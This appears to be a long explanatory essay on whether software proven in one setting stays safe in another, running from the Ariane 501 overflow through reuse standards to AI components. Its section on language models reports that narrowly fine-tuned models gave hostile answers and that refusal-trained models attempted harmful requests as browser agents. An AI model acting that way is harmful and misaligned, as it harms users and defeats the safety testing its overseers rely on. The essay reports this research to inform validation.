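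If the program also capped `scaled` at both ends of the 16-bit range, as the SRI did for the vertical bias (BV), the value converted on the third line would be at most 32,767 for any v. The tool could then prove the conversion safe without any information about the rocket.

Control software repeats its calculations thousands of times in a flight. The tool covers all the repetitions at once by enlarging the intervals until another repetition can't take any value outside them. This guarantees an answer but can make the intervals so wide that the tool warns of errors that can't occur. For example, an engineer might enter the velocities of the entire ascent instead of the first 40 seconds. The tool could then flag BH even on Ariane 4, unless it also determined that alignment stops before the rocket is moving fast.

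Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues write in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that one safe limit for an input range is the largest value the hardware register can hold. Otherwise the user enters a range, and the tool assumes it is correct. They urge users to review these entries with the utmost care because the results hold only for runs that stay within them.

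When the Ariane engineers analysed the conversions by hand, they in effect raised a correct alarm about BH and then dismissed it. A tool would have raised the same alarm, but to dismiss it they would have had to enter a numerical range for BH, which somebody could later have compared with the new trajectory. If the project had rerun the analysis for Ariane 5 with the old range, however, it would have obtained the same proof that the conversion could not overflow.

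### Static analysis on Ariane software

*Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation* (Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues) describes how these tools reached the Ariane programme. Around 1993 INRIA developed IABC, a tool to detect errors such as overflows and divisions by zero. Developers then extended it to handle Ariane 5's Ada software, and Polyspace Technologies turned it into a commercial product. The account doesn't date the first use on Ariane 5, so it doesn't show that engineers could have analysed the SRI this way before June 1996.

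The aerospace company Astrium used the commercial tool for all its critical space software and found it helpful, but the tool raised so many false alarms about floating-point calculations that users had to switch off its analysis of floating-point overflows. Without that analysis, the tool was much less useful. Astrium had also planned to use static analysis while developing the safety software of the ATV, a European spacecraft, but gave up because of the false alarms.

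The error on Flight 501 was an integer overflow, so switching off the floating-point analysis might not have hidden it. But the number that overflowed came from a floating-point calculation, and a tool that can't put narrow limits on such a calculation will also flag many harmless conversions. Engineers working through hundreds of alarms may dismiss a real one, and Garlington had a similar fear about long lists of preconditions.

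Bouissou and colleagues tried a newer tool, Astrée, on a version of the ATV software. Polyspace's product had left several hundred false alarms, and Astrée ended with none. It analysed the control part, about 8,000 lines, in two and a half minutes on a laptop. The team included Astrée's developers, who had an interest in a good result. To reach zero, the team added a few range checks to the program and supplied "known facts", statements that Astrée treats as true. They also had to analyse a C version of the software, because Astrée couldn't process Ada, the language of the SRI and of the ATV's own flight software.

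Engineers could reuse much of this preparation on similar software, including a library of mathematical functions and the best compiler settings. But Bouissou and colleagues state that engineers must redefine the environment, such as the acceptable input values, for each project.

### Which defences needed the Ariane 5 trajectory

The table compares the main defences, assuming that engineers otherwise left the SRI as it was:

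| Defence | Needed the Ariane 5 trajectory? | Likely effect on Flight 501 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precondition in the code, read by reviewers | Yes | Might have revealed the conflict |
| Velocity limit in the SRI's specification | Yes | Probably would have revealed it to the industrial architect |
| Explicit "no handler" entry | Not to raise the question, but to answer it | Might have revealed the conflict |
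| Test of the real SRI with alignment running | Yes | Would have exposed the failure |
| Static analysis of the unprotected conversion | Not to raise an alarm, but to judge whether it was real | Would have flagged BH, unless engineers entered the Ariane 4 range |
| Precondition checked in flight | No | None, because the SRI would still have shut down |
| Cap on BH | No | Would have prevented the overflow |
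| Stopping alignment at lift-off | No | Would have prevented the overflow |
| Stopping only the alignment task after an exception | No | Would have kept the attitude data coming |

The test is the strongest of the defences that needed the trajectory, because it required no one to know about BH or read a condition correctly. The last three defences in the table would have worked on any trajectory, and two of them would have taken no processor time in normal flight. Engineers would have had to add a check for the cap, which they had wanted to avoid.

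These three defences would have worked without engineers knowing the trajectory only because the rocket did not need BH after lift-off. If engineers capped a value that the attitude calculation needed, the SRI would keep running but send the OBC wrong data.

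## Whether past service shows that software is safe in a new setting

The SRI had worked well on Ariane 4 before it was reused on Ariane 5. The inquiry board saw a risk in treating that record as validation, but engineers routinely rely on service records, often with good reason. How strongly a service record supports using software in a new setting depends on what the record measured.

### What a run of successes can prove

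Suppose a component has the same probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of successes would be surprising. To find the largest p that still fits the record reasonably well, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This "rule of three" gives an upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate. A component with a failure rate above 3/n would complete n uses without a failure less than 5% of the time. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe the rule as very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*,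 recommend it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 operations. With 10 uses, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. With 50 uses, they give 6% and 5.8%.

If the SRI had flown 50 times on Ariane 4 without failing (a round number for illustration), its failure rate could therefore still have been as high as 6% per flight. So the record was fairly weak evidence that the SRI would work even on the next Ariane 4 flight. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 flights without a failure, far more than a rocket programme can expect to make.

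For Ariane 5 it was much weaker, because the rule holds only while the conditions of use stay the same. Given the same inputs and starting state, the SRI's program does the same thing every time, so p is the chance that a flight brings inputs the program can't handle. No Ariane 4 flight could push BH past its limit, so each flight repeated an overflow test that the SRI had already passed.

A simple formula shows how quickly a move uses up a good record. Let r be the share of missions in the new setting that resemble the old ones. The record doesn't rule out that the software fails on every other mission, so the bound on the failure rate becomes

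r × 3/n + (1 − r).

With r = 90%, the bound is about 15% after 50 old flights and still 10% after a million. On every normal Ariane 5 flight, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as on Ariane 4, so for this fault r was 0 and the bound was 100%, the same as for an SRI that had never flown. The record was still some evidence that the SRI would correctly do work that hadn't changed, such as finding level and north while the rocket stood on the pad.

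Measurements from those flights would have been more useful than the number of successes, which would have been the same if BH had reached 99% of its limit. In the earlier example with steady growth, BH reached 27% of its limit on Ariane 4. If engineers had logged the highest BH on a single flight, they could have multiplied it by five and found that Ariane 5 would exceed the limit.

### Other software that ran into trouble after a move

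Nancy Leveson and Kathryn Weiss, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bring together several other cases in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (2004). They wanted to know what engineers must write down before they can reuse control software safely.

The oldest case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients with overdoses in the 1980s. One of the software errors behind the deaths was also present in an earlier model, the Therac-20, where it did no harm. The Therac-20 had separate hardware interlocks that could block a dangerous beam. The Therac-25 left more of this protection to its software, so it was no longer safe to assume that something else would catch a software mistake. The new setting removed a safeguard, whereas on Ariane 5 it placed harsher demands on the software. The Therac-20's clean record resulted from its software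 and interlocks together, and nobody could have told from that record alone which of them had prevented harm.

The interruption in 1998 of SOHO, a solar observatory run by ESA and NASA, is closer to the Ariane case. Ground controllers reused software modules that depended on critical, unrecorded assumptions about how the spacecraft's gyroscopes were operating, and the new use violated those assumptions. But the SOHO software had also been altered, whereas the Ariane 5 engineers had deliberately left the alignment code unchanged. The SOHO accident report lists as one factor that the person who modified the procedure didn't know enough about the system.

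NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999, is an even clearer case of changed code. To calculate the effect of firing the thrusters, its team reused software from an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. The old equation correctly converted imperial units to metric ones by multiplying by about 4.5. The new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size, so the team replaced the equation and unknowingly removed the conversion. The developers later explained that the factor had been "buried in the equation" and that no comment in the code made it obvious. Leveson and Weiss note with surprise that the official accident report doesn't mention this.

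In the fourth case, United Space Alliance, the company that ran the Space Shuttle for NASA, tried to use aircraft GPS receivers in space. It expected a proven product to need little adaptation or testing. No spacecraft was lost, but the work took far more time and money than planned. John Goodman, who described the project, found that some design faults never showed up in aircraft, which fly for minutes or hours, but could appear on much longer space flights.

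Suppose a receiver counts the seconds since it was switched on and stores the count as a 16-bit signed integer, which overflows after about 9.1 hours. An airline that switches the receiver off after each eight-hour flight could use it for a million hours without seeing the fault. On a spacecraft that leaves the receiver on, the fault would appear on the first day. Total hours of service are the wrong measure here because the fault depends on the longest unbroken run.

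Goodman also found that suppliers sometimes knew about an error and left it in place because it had "no impact" on the current user. Such an error can pass from product to product until it reaches a user it does affect. When software moves to a new setting, the supplier's list of known problems is therefore worth rereading, including the entries that earlier users dismissed.

Leveson and Weiss chose these cases because something went wrong, and most successful reuse is never investigated, so the cases can't show how often reuse fails. They do show that moving software to a new setting can break several kinds of assumption, and that comparing trajectories or input values would not have caught all of them. An engineer would have had to compare the safeguards around the software for the Therac-25, and the length of each flight for the GPS receivers.

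### Reusing the specification instead of the code

In three of the four cases, the missing information was about why the software worked. Leveson and Weiss conclude that engineers should reuse the specification and produce the code again. Coding is a small part of developing control software, they argue, and tools can do some of it automatically. Repeating it costs little compared with showing that old code is still valid. The specification must contain:

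- the reasons for the design decisions and the assumptions behind them
- the assumptions about the operating environment, including how other components behave
- links from each system requirement through the design to the code, and back again
- the original hazard analysis (a study of how the system could cause harm) and the safety constraints that it placed on the component

They would keep all this in an "intent specification", a format Leveson had developed. It describes a system at several levels, from its overall purpose down to the code, and each level gives the reasons for the one below. An engineer who wants to reuse a component can follow links up to see what it assumes. If an assumption no longer holds, the engineer can follow links down to the parts of the design that depend on it.

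Weiss tried this on SPHERES, a set of small experimental satellites that MIT built to fly inside the International Space Station. One design entry records that two thrusters can produce a pure push or a pure turn, "assuming uniform mass and inertia properties". If somebody later mounted a heavy camera on one side of a satellite, they could see from this entry which calculation to check. The limit on BH should have had an entry like this.

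Building a library of reusable specifications took about six person-weeks. Adding a second satellite and a new control program then took less than an hour, and the team checked the result in simulation. The time saved is promising, but it came from one project whose parts were designed to fit together. The satellites had not yet flown, and the trial didn't test whether an engineer from another organisation would notice a broken assumption. Leveson and Weiss want more thorough validation in realistic projects.

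Since the early 1990s, the developers of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, have prepared each new version by changing a model of the required behaviour, checking the model and only then changing the code. This shows that a team can keep such a model up to date for years. It is weaker evidence about reusing software in a new setting, as Ariane 5 did, because TCAS kept doing the same job.

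The SRI's history suggests that reusing a specification isn't enough. If Ladkin's account is right, the calculation that overflowed had already been kept in an earlier rewrite, when laser gyroscopes replaced mechanical ones, because it was in the old requirements. New code written from an old specification will reproduce whatever is obsolete in it. The first item in Leveson and Weiss's list is meant to prevent this, since a calculation whose stated purpose is to correct a mechanical gyroscope looks out of place in a unit that has none.

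### What rewriting gives up

Old code has the advantage that earlier users have already found some of its errors, while engineers who rewrite it may introduce new ones. This happened with Mars Climate Orbiter, whose engineers replaced a correct inherited equation with a wrong one. Jézéquel and Meyer thought that rewriting software was probably safer than reusing it without a specification. But rewriting is also unsafe without a clear statement of what the old code does, which the Orbiter's team lacked.

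Good documentation also takes a lot of effort. Leveson (1999), in a set of lecture notes, reports that documenting a reusable component took one to two times as much effort as designing it, and that a project recovered the extra cost only after the fifth use. Many components are never used five times. In an experiment at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the next project reused about 70% of the modules, but reuse then fell so quickly that Goddard never recovered the extra cost of making them reusable. Leveson and Weiss cite a personal communication for this, so the details are hard to check.

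The cost is hard to recover, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 70% of the modules are useful in the second project and the share halves with each project after that. Even over an endless series of projects, the average module would be reused only 0.7 + 0.35 + 0.175 + … = 1.4 times, well short of five uses in total.

Leveson and Weiss explain the fall by noting that organisations build new systems to do something different. The same reasoning applies to safety, because the share r of missions that resemble the old ones is likely to shrink with each new project, and a record from three projects ago may cover very little of the current one. Dropping a module that no longer fits can be a sign of good engineering, even if it makes reuse less economical.

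Engineers mostly do the opposite of what Leveson and Weiss recommend. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2016) cite a study of the US aerospace industry which found that developers reuse code most of the time, but requirements and architectures much less often. This is understandable because code runs at once and its savings appear in the first project, while a recorded assumption helps only if a later project would otherwise have broken it.

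### What current rules require before engineers rely on earlier use

Safety standards allow some credit for earlier use, under conditions. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets objectives for developing and checking that software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as a way to meet its regulations. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) covers components, such as operating systems, that a supplier develops for use in many aircraft systems. It supplements the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, and the FAA still listed it as active in August 2025. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) covers software that the agency approved under older versions of the standard.

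A manufacturer that lacks some of the usual evidence may also cite the software's service history, meaning how it has performed in use. DO-178C covers this in much more detail than DO-178B did. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) advises FAA engineers to involve technical specialists whenever an applicant cites service history.

Other industries have similar arrangements. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, provides for a "safety element out of context", which a supplier develops for an assumed vehicle before knowing the real one. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, allows a "proven in use" argument based on earlier operation. The table compares what each approach requires.

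| Basis for credit | What the supplier or applicant must state | What the integrator must check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reusable component (FAA) | Assumptions about use, limitations, interfaces, known problems, and any work left for the integrator | That the assumptions hold, that known problems do no harm in the new system, and that timing and memory are adequate |
| Unmodified software with an earlier approval (FAA) | How critical a use the software was approved for, and under which version of the standard | That this level is high enough, and that problems from earlier use don't threaten the new installation |
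| Service history (DO-178C) | How long the software ran, how failures were recorded, and what changed in the meantime | That the earlier inputs, operating modes and equipment are relevant to the new use |
| Safety element out of context (ISO 26262) | The assumed safety requirements and the assumed vehicle | That the assumptions hold in the real vehicle, or what must change if they don't |
| Proven in use (IEC 61508) | The exact version, its conditions of use and its failures | That the new conditions are the same or close enough |

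The aviation rules would not have applied to a rocket, but the SRI is a useful test of them. The procedure for reusable components comes closest to what the inquiry board wanted. If an integrator doesn't meet one of the supplier's assumptions, it gets no credit for the objective that depended on it. In its acceptance letters, the FAA typically emphasises that accepting a component in one project does not approve it in another. Any change to the component ends the acceptance, so even a small correction isn't assumed to be harmless.

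However, a supplier can declare only the assumptions it knows about. The SRI's engineers had not worked out what kept BH in range, so they might have declared nothing. Two other provisions need less foresight. The first requires everyone involved to test how the component handles unexpected or out-of-range data. A test with deliberately excessive velocities and alignment switched on could have exposed the overflow, even if the testers had never seen the Ariane 5 trajectory. The second requires the supplier and integrator to identify functions the new system doesn't need and show how those functions will stay off. For Ariane 5, this would have raised the question of why alignment ran after lift-off.

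The procedure for previously approved software is less demanding. The applicant first looks for safety problems in earlier installations, then checks whether the original approval was for a sufficiently critical use. If both checks are satisfactory and the software needs no changes, the FAA accepts the original approval as the basis for the software in the new system. The SRI would probably have passed, because it had worked well on Ariane 4 and the limit on BH had never caused a problem that anyone could report. The new system as a whole still needs approval, and the mismatch would have had to be found at that stage.

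DO-178B defined service history as a period in which the software operates "within a known environment" while somebody records its failures. In *Software Service History Handbook*, a study for the FAA, Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) call the idea fairly simple in theory but "extremely problematic" in practice. They report that a group working on ground systems for air traffic tried to set minimum service periods for different levels of risk but could not agree on them.

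A later European guideline for air traffic software did set such periods, as summarised in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016). The guideline doesn't accept service history at all for the most critical software. For the next level, it requires at least a year, or 8,760 hours, without a failure. By the rule of three, that means a failure rate of at most about one per 2,900 hours, provided the new conditions match the old ones.

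Mutuel and colleagues, who worked for the avionics company Thales, devote much of their report to checking that match. One test compares the old and new ranges of each input. If the old range covers the new one, the record remains relevant. If it doesn't, engineers must make additional checks or show from earlier tests that the software can handle the wider range. Timing matters too. In one example, a program reports a fault if it receives no data for more than 100 milliseconds. It worked with a sender that transmitted every 40 milliseconds, but with a new sender that transmits every 100, even a slight delay could trigger the fault report, although every value sent is correct.

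They also describe a related standard for air traffic systems that addresses almost exactly what happened to the SRI. Under this standard, if the earlier use kept some kinds of abnormal input from reaching the software, the applicant must either show that the new use will do the same or test the software with those inputs. Ariane 4 had kept large values of BH from reaching the conversion by building up horizontal velocity slowly.

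These checks are so strict that, according to Mutuel and colleagues, most paths through their decision procedure end with engineers discarding the service history. Some good evidence is lost this way, which is hard to avoid when nobody recorded the conditions in which the software ran.

Even a strict comparison can miss the difference if it is too broad. Both Ariane rockets eventually reached the very high horizontal velocities needed for orbit, so an engineer who compared the range of velocities over the whole flight might have concluded that Ariane 4's record covered Ariane 5. The difference appears only in the first 40 seconds, while alignment was running. DO-178C calls for applicants to consider each operating mode, but engineers could have applied this here only if they knew that alignment was still running after lift-off.

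## Whether the assumptions of an AI component can be written down

To decide whether an old record covers a new setting, somebody has to know which conditions to compare. For the SRI, the condition that mattered was the limit on BH. An engineer could derive it from the code, and crossing it raised an exception. An AI component that has learned its behaviour from data usually has no such limit, no code from which an engineer could derive one, and no exception to signal a breach.

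### What changes when a component learns from data

Most current AI components are neural networks. A network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into another list, such as a score for each kind of traffic sign. It does this through layers of simple calculations with adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights, often millions of them, until the outputs match a large set of examples. Because nobody chose the weights, nobody has considered them one by one, as the SRI's engineers considered BH.

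Developers then test the network on examples that they kept out of training. The result is an average, which is a different kind of statement from a limit. Let e(x) be the chance that the network gets input x wrong, and P(x) the share of x among the test examples. The test estimates

error in testing = Σ P(x) e(x).

In use, inputs arrive in different proportions, Q(x), and the error becomes

error in use = Σ Q(x) e(x).

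Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which an AI system was trained or tested (P) and the data it receives in use (Q). For the SRI, the test was whether every planned flight lay inside a set A of acceptable flights. But under distribution shift, an AI system's error can rise even if every new input lies inside the old range.

Suppose a medical model catches 80% of straightforward cases and 40% of complicated ones. In a hospital where three quarters of the cases are straightforward, it catches 70% overall. In a hospital where only a quarter are straightforward, it catches 50%. Both hospitals see the same kinds of patients in different proportions, so an engineer who compared the ranges of the inputs would find nothing wrong.

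The error e(x) can also change, because the same input may mean something different in a new place. If a model uses an antibiotic order as a sign of infection, it will do worse in a hospital that routinely gives antibiotics before operations.

Networks usually give no warning of either change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes networks that two researchers in Romania trained on photographs of German road signs. The most accurate one recognised 96.5% of German test signs, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, so it made about five times as many mistakes on Chinese signs as on German ones. The Belgian and Chinese figures overstate how well it would do abroad, because the researchers had removed all foreign signs without a German counterpart, leaving only 15 of the 58 Chinese categories.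 A car in China would also encounter signs from the other 43, and the network would give each of them a German label because it can only output German categories.

When an AI component misreads a road sign, the error leaves no record for investigators, unlike the exception on Flight 501. This also weakens service history as evidence, because that history can include only the failures somebody noticed.

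Baber's way of deriving a precondition doesn't help here, because it starts from a formula for the desired result. Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a stop sign", which is why developers train a network to recognise one.

### A sepsis predictor in different hospitals

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of medical records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model used fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Its copies therefore shared any built-in assumptions, as the two SRIs did.

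Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan, well below the figures Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across several such studies from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

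Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The model gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers compared the scores with a standard clinical definition of sepsis, which 3.3% of the visits met. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score at each one that would have caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

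| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so its best result was about as good as the new version's worst. But a threshold that works at one site can be badly wrong at another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

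Even a model that treats every patient equally well can give worse alerts after a move. Let π be the share of visits that involve sepsis, s the share of sepsis cases the model flags, and f the share of other visits it flags by mistake. The share of flagged visits that really involve sepsis is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

At Michigan, s was 0.60, f was 0.17 and π was 0.041, which means 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. At MetroHealth, only 1.8% of visits involved sepsis. If s and f were the same there as at Michigan, the share would fall to 6%, and staff would have to check more than twice as many flagged patients for each real case. A developer could state this dependence exactly, because π is a single number that every hospital can estimate.

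The model also came with a condition that closely resembles a precondition. Epic advised hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless the patient already had a complete blood count, because such scores had varied too much in its own tests. A hospital can easily check this condition, and it should, because 30% of the patients with sepsis at Michigan met the definition within the first hour and without a blood count (last row of the table). The model had no usable score for them in time. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and analyse blood, so the same restriction leaves many more patients without a timely score at some hospitals than at others.

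The other conditions are harder to state. Wong and colleagues think that the model recognises sepsis more easily in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital, and that it does worse where patients have more complicated illnesses. The missing blood counts may also have affected the sites differently. Four health systems are too few to separate these explanations, and knowing the right one would still not set a precise limit on where the model can be used. For example, the AUROC was higher at the two sites where more cases began in the emergency department, but there is no particular percentage of such cases below which the model stops being useful.

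The model may also change the conditions it operates in. Its alerts can lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, and because the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders, the alerts could make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Still, a hospital's conditions can change after it has tested a model, whereas Flight 501's trajectory was set before launch.

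The study is good evidence that measuring performance at each new site reveals differences that the product's general description doesn't. It can't show how the model would do without local adjustment, or whether the alerts saved lives. A fifth hospital would have to measure its own performance, because nobody has a list of conditions that would let it predict the result from the table.

### Language models after fine-tuning or with tools

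Ariane 5's designers kept the SRI but used it in a new environment. Companies that adopt a language model often change the model as well, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job). Fine-tuning alters the weights, so the developer's safety tests were run on a different component from the one the company uses.

Fine-tuning a model for one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of writing insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, which the original model did not do.

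In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, and the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so a written assumption about the code alone would not have captured the difference. The apparent intention behind the examples mattered, and that is much harder to specify than the size of a number.

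Training data can cause problems even when, unlike insecure code, it is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that ordinary, widely used instruction data also weakened models' safety training, though less than harmful data did. A company could therefore follow the apparently sensible rule "do not fine-tune on harmful examples" and still lose some of the behaviour that the original tests had measured.

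Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment after narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven, varying from one test question to another. They recorded the models' internal activations on the test questions before fine-tuning and found that these could help predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall.

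Uneven damage is harder to test for. If fine-tuning had damaged a model's answers on 10% of topics (an invented figure), a test of 20 random topics would miss all the damaged ones about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Testers might be able to use the model's internal values to predict where to look, but Zhang and colleagues report only potential signals of this kind, not a limit that a company could check before it starts training.

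Giving a model tools changes its environment but not its weights. In chat, a person reads the answer and decides what to do. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, carries out steps itself and reads what the tools return. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) found that models which refused harmful requests in chat often attempted similar requests when they controlled a browser. The models tested are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current models, but the study still shows that testing a model in chat does not establish how it will behave as an agent.

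Moving a model to a new setting can remove a safeguard, as happened with the Therac-25. In chat, a person reads the model's answer before acting on it, and a chat test doesn't show how much depends on that person.

Some conditions for language models are easy to write down. A developer can list the version of the weights, the languages, the tools and the instructions it tested, and a customer can check each item. But the list covers only tested configurations, and it gives no reason to think that a configuration just outside it is unsafe or that everything inside it is safe. These experiments support retesting a model after fine-tuning it or adding tools, although they don't show that every such change does harm.

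### Proofs that hold inside a box

Neural networks can have exact preconditions when someone proves a property of them. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

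Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

Guy Katz and colleagues developed a way to prove properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 units that output either their input or zero, whichever is larger. Once we know which units output zero, the calculation is linear and easy to check, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. The method searches for an input that would violate the property and considers both possibilities for a unit only when it has to. Settling about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the others. If the search shows there is no such input, the property holds for all of the infinitely many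 inputs in the stated range.

One of the ten properties says that a network will not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The exact condition is a box, with a range for each input:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead
- intruder's heading at least 3.10 radians from one's own, where π would be exactly opposite
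- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and intruder's speed at least 960

The proof succeeded for all 42 networks to which this property applied. It does not cover an intruder at 1,900 feet. Multiplying the box's shares of the five ranges shows that it makes up about one part in 40 million of the system's operating range. That figure understates the proof's value, because close head-on encounters are especially dangerous, but it shows how little of the network's behaviour one property describes.

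Larger boxes were harder to check. Another property, about distant and much slower intruders, covers about one part in 5,000 of the range. The method proved it for 41 of 45 networks and timed out on the other four. A third property covers the entire range for one network, and the method timed out on it.

The SRI's specification lacked boxes like these. An engineer who wants to rely on a proved property can compare each range with the new aircraft's flights. But the researchers chose the edges of each box, whereas the limit on BH existed whether or not anyone wrote it down. The network may work well or fail badly outside a box, and the proof doesn't show which.

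### What the newest verification tools cover

Tools have improved greatly since 2017. In the main part of the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which a small team built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

The networks are also larger, including one with 138 million weights that classifies photographs. But many of the input ranges covered by the proofs are still very small. In one set of problems, each colour value in a picture may change by only 1 step out of 255, and in another, a camera may move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof shows that a tiny disturbance will not change the network's answer, but not that the answer was right for a new street, hospital or country.

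One set of language problems shows the difficulty particularly well. The task is to recognise sentences in which, for example, a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The researchers wrote variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn every variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The tools then tried to prove that a small network classifies everything in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A user might also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and nobody can tell from the wording alone whether it does.

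Like the SRI software, even a correct proof about a network depends on its environment. Most proof methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and different software may round the same calculation differently or do its steps in a different order. The competition's organisers therefore had to settle on one version of the software used to check counterexamples, but a result very close to a boundary could still change on another system. *Reluplex* also used rounded numbers and did not guarantee that its answers were free of rounding errors.

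### Proofs about the whole aircraft or car

A correct answer to one input does not guarantee a safe flight, because each turn changes the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the ACAS Xu networks together with a simple model of both aircraft. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from possible collisions and usually needed no more than a minute to find a flight on which the system failed. In one, the networks turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving clear.

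Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system was safe. They proved it safe when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version that rounds the positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a case where the aircraft collided when using the original networks. A speed range like this is the kind of restriction the inquiry board wanted for the SRI.

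Ordinary testing would have given the wrong limit. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations of encounters in which the aircraft started at different altitudes. Among the few collisions, the highest own speed was 343 feet per second. A tester might have concluded that anything above 400 was safe, although the danger extended to at least 964.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, studied a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Their proofs have no time limit, so they cover the rest of the flight and not only the next few seconds. They examined eight networks, assuming that the other aircraft, called the intruder, was flying level. Two were safe, and six could give advice that led to a near collision. When they allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found dangerous cases for the two safe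 networks as well. As with the SRI, a correct result stopped applying when another vehicle behaved differently, but here the condition "intruder in level flight" was written next to the proof.

Cameras make the conditions much harder to state, because thousands of pixels depend on light, weather and scenery. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the camera with a second network that generates the picture the camera would capture. Its inputs are the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. An engineer can compare those ranges with the conditions on a real road, but could not do so with ranges for individual pixels. In an emergency braking task with colour pictures, the method either proved safe or marked unsafe more than 80% of the possible starting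 states. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the real vehicle only as far as the artificial pictures are faithful.

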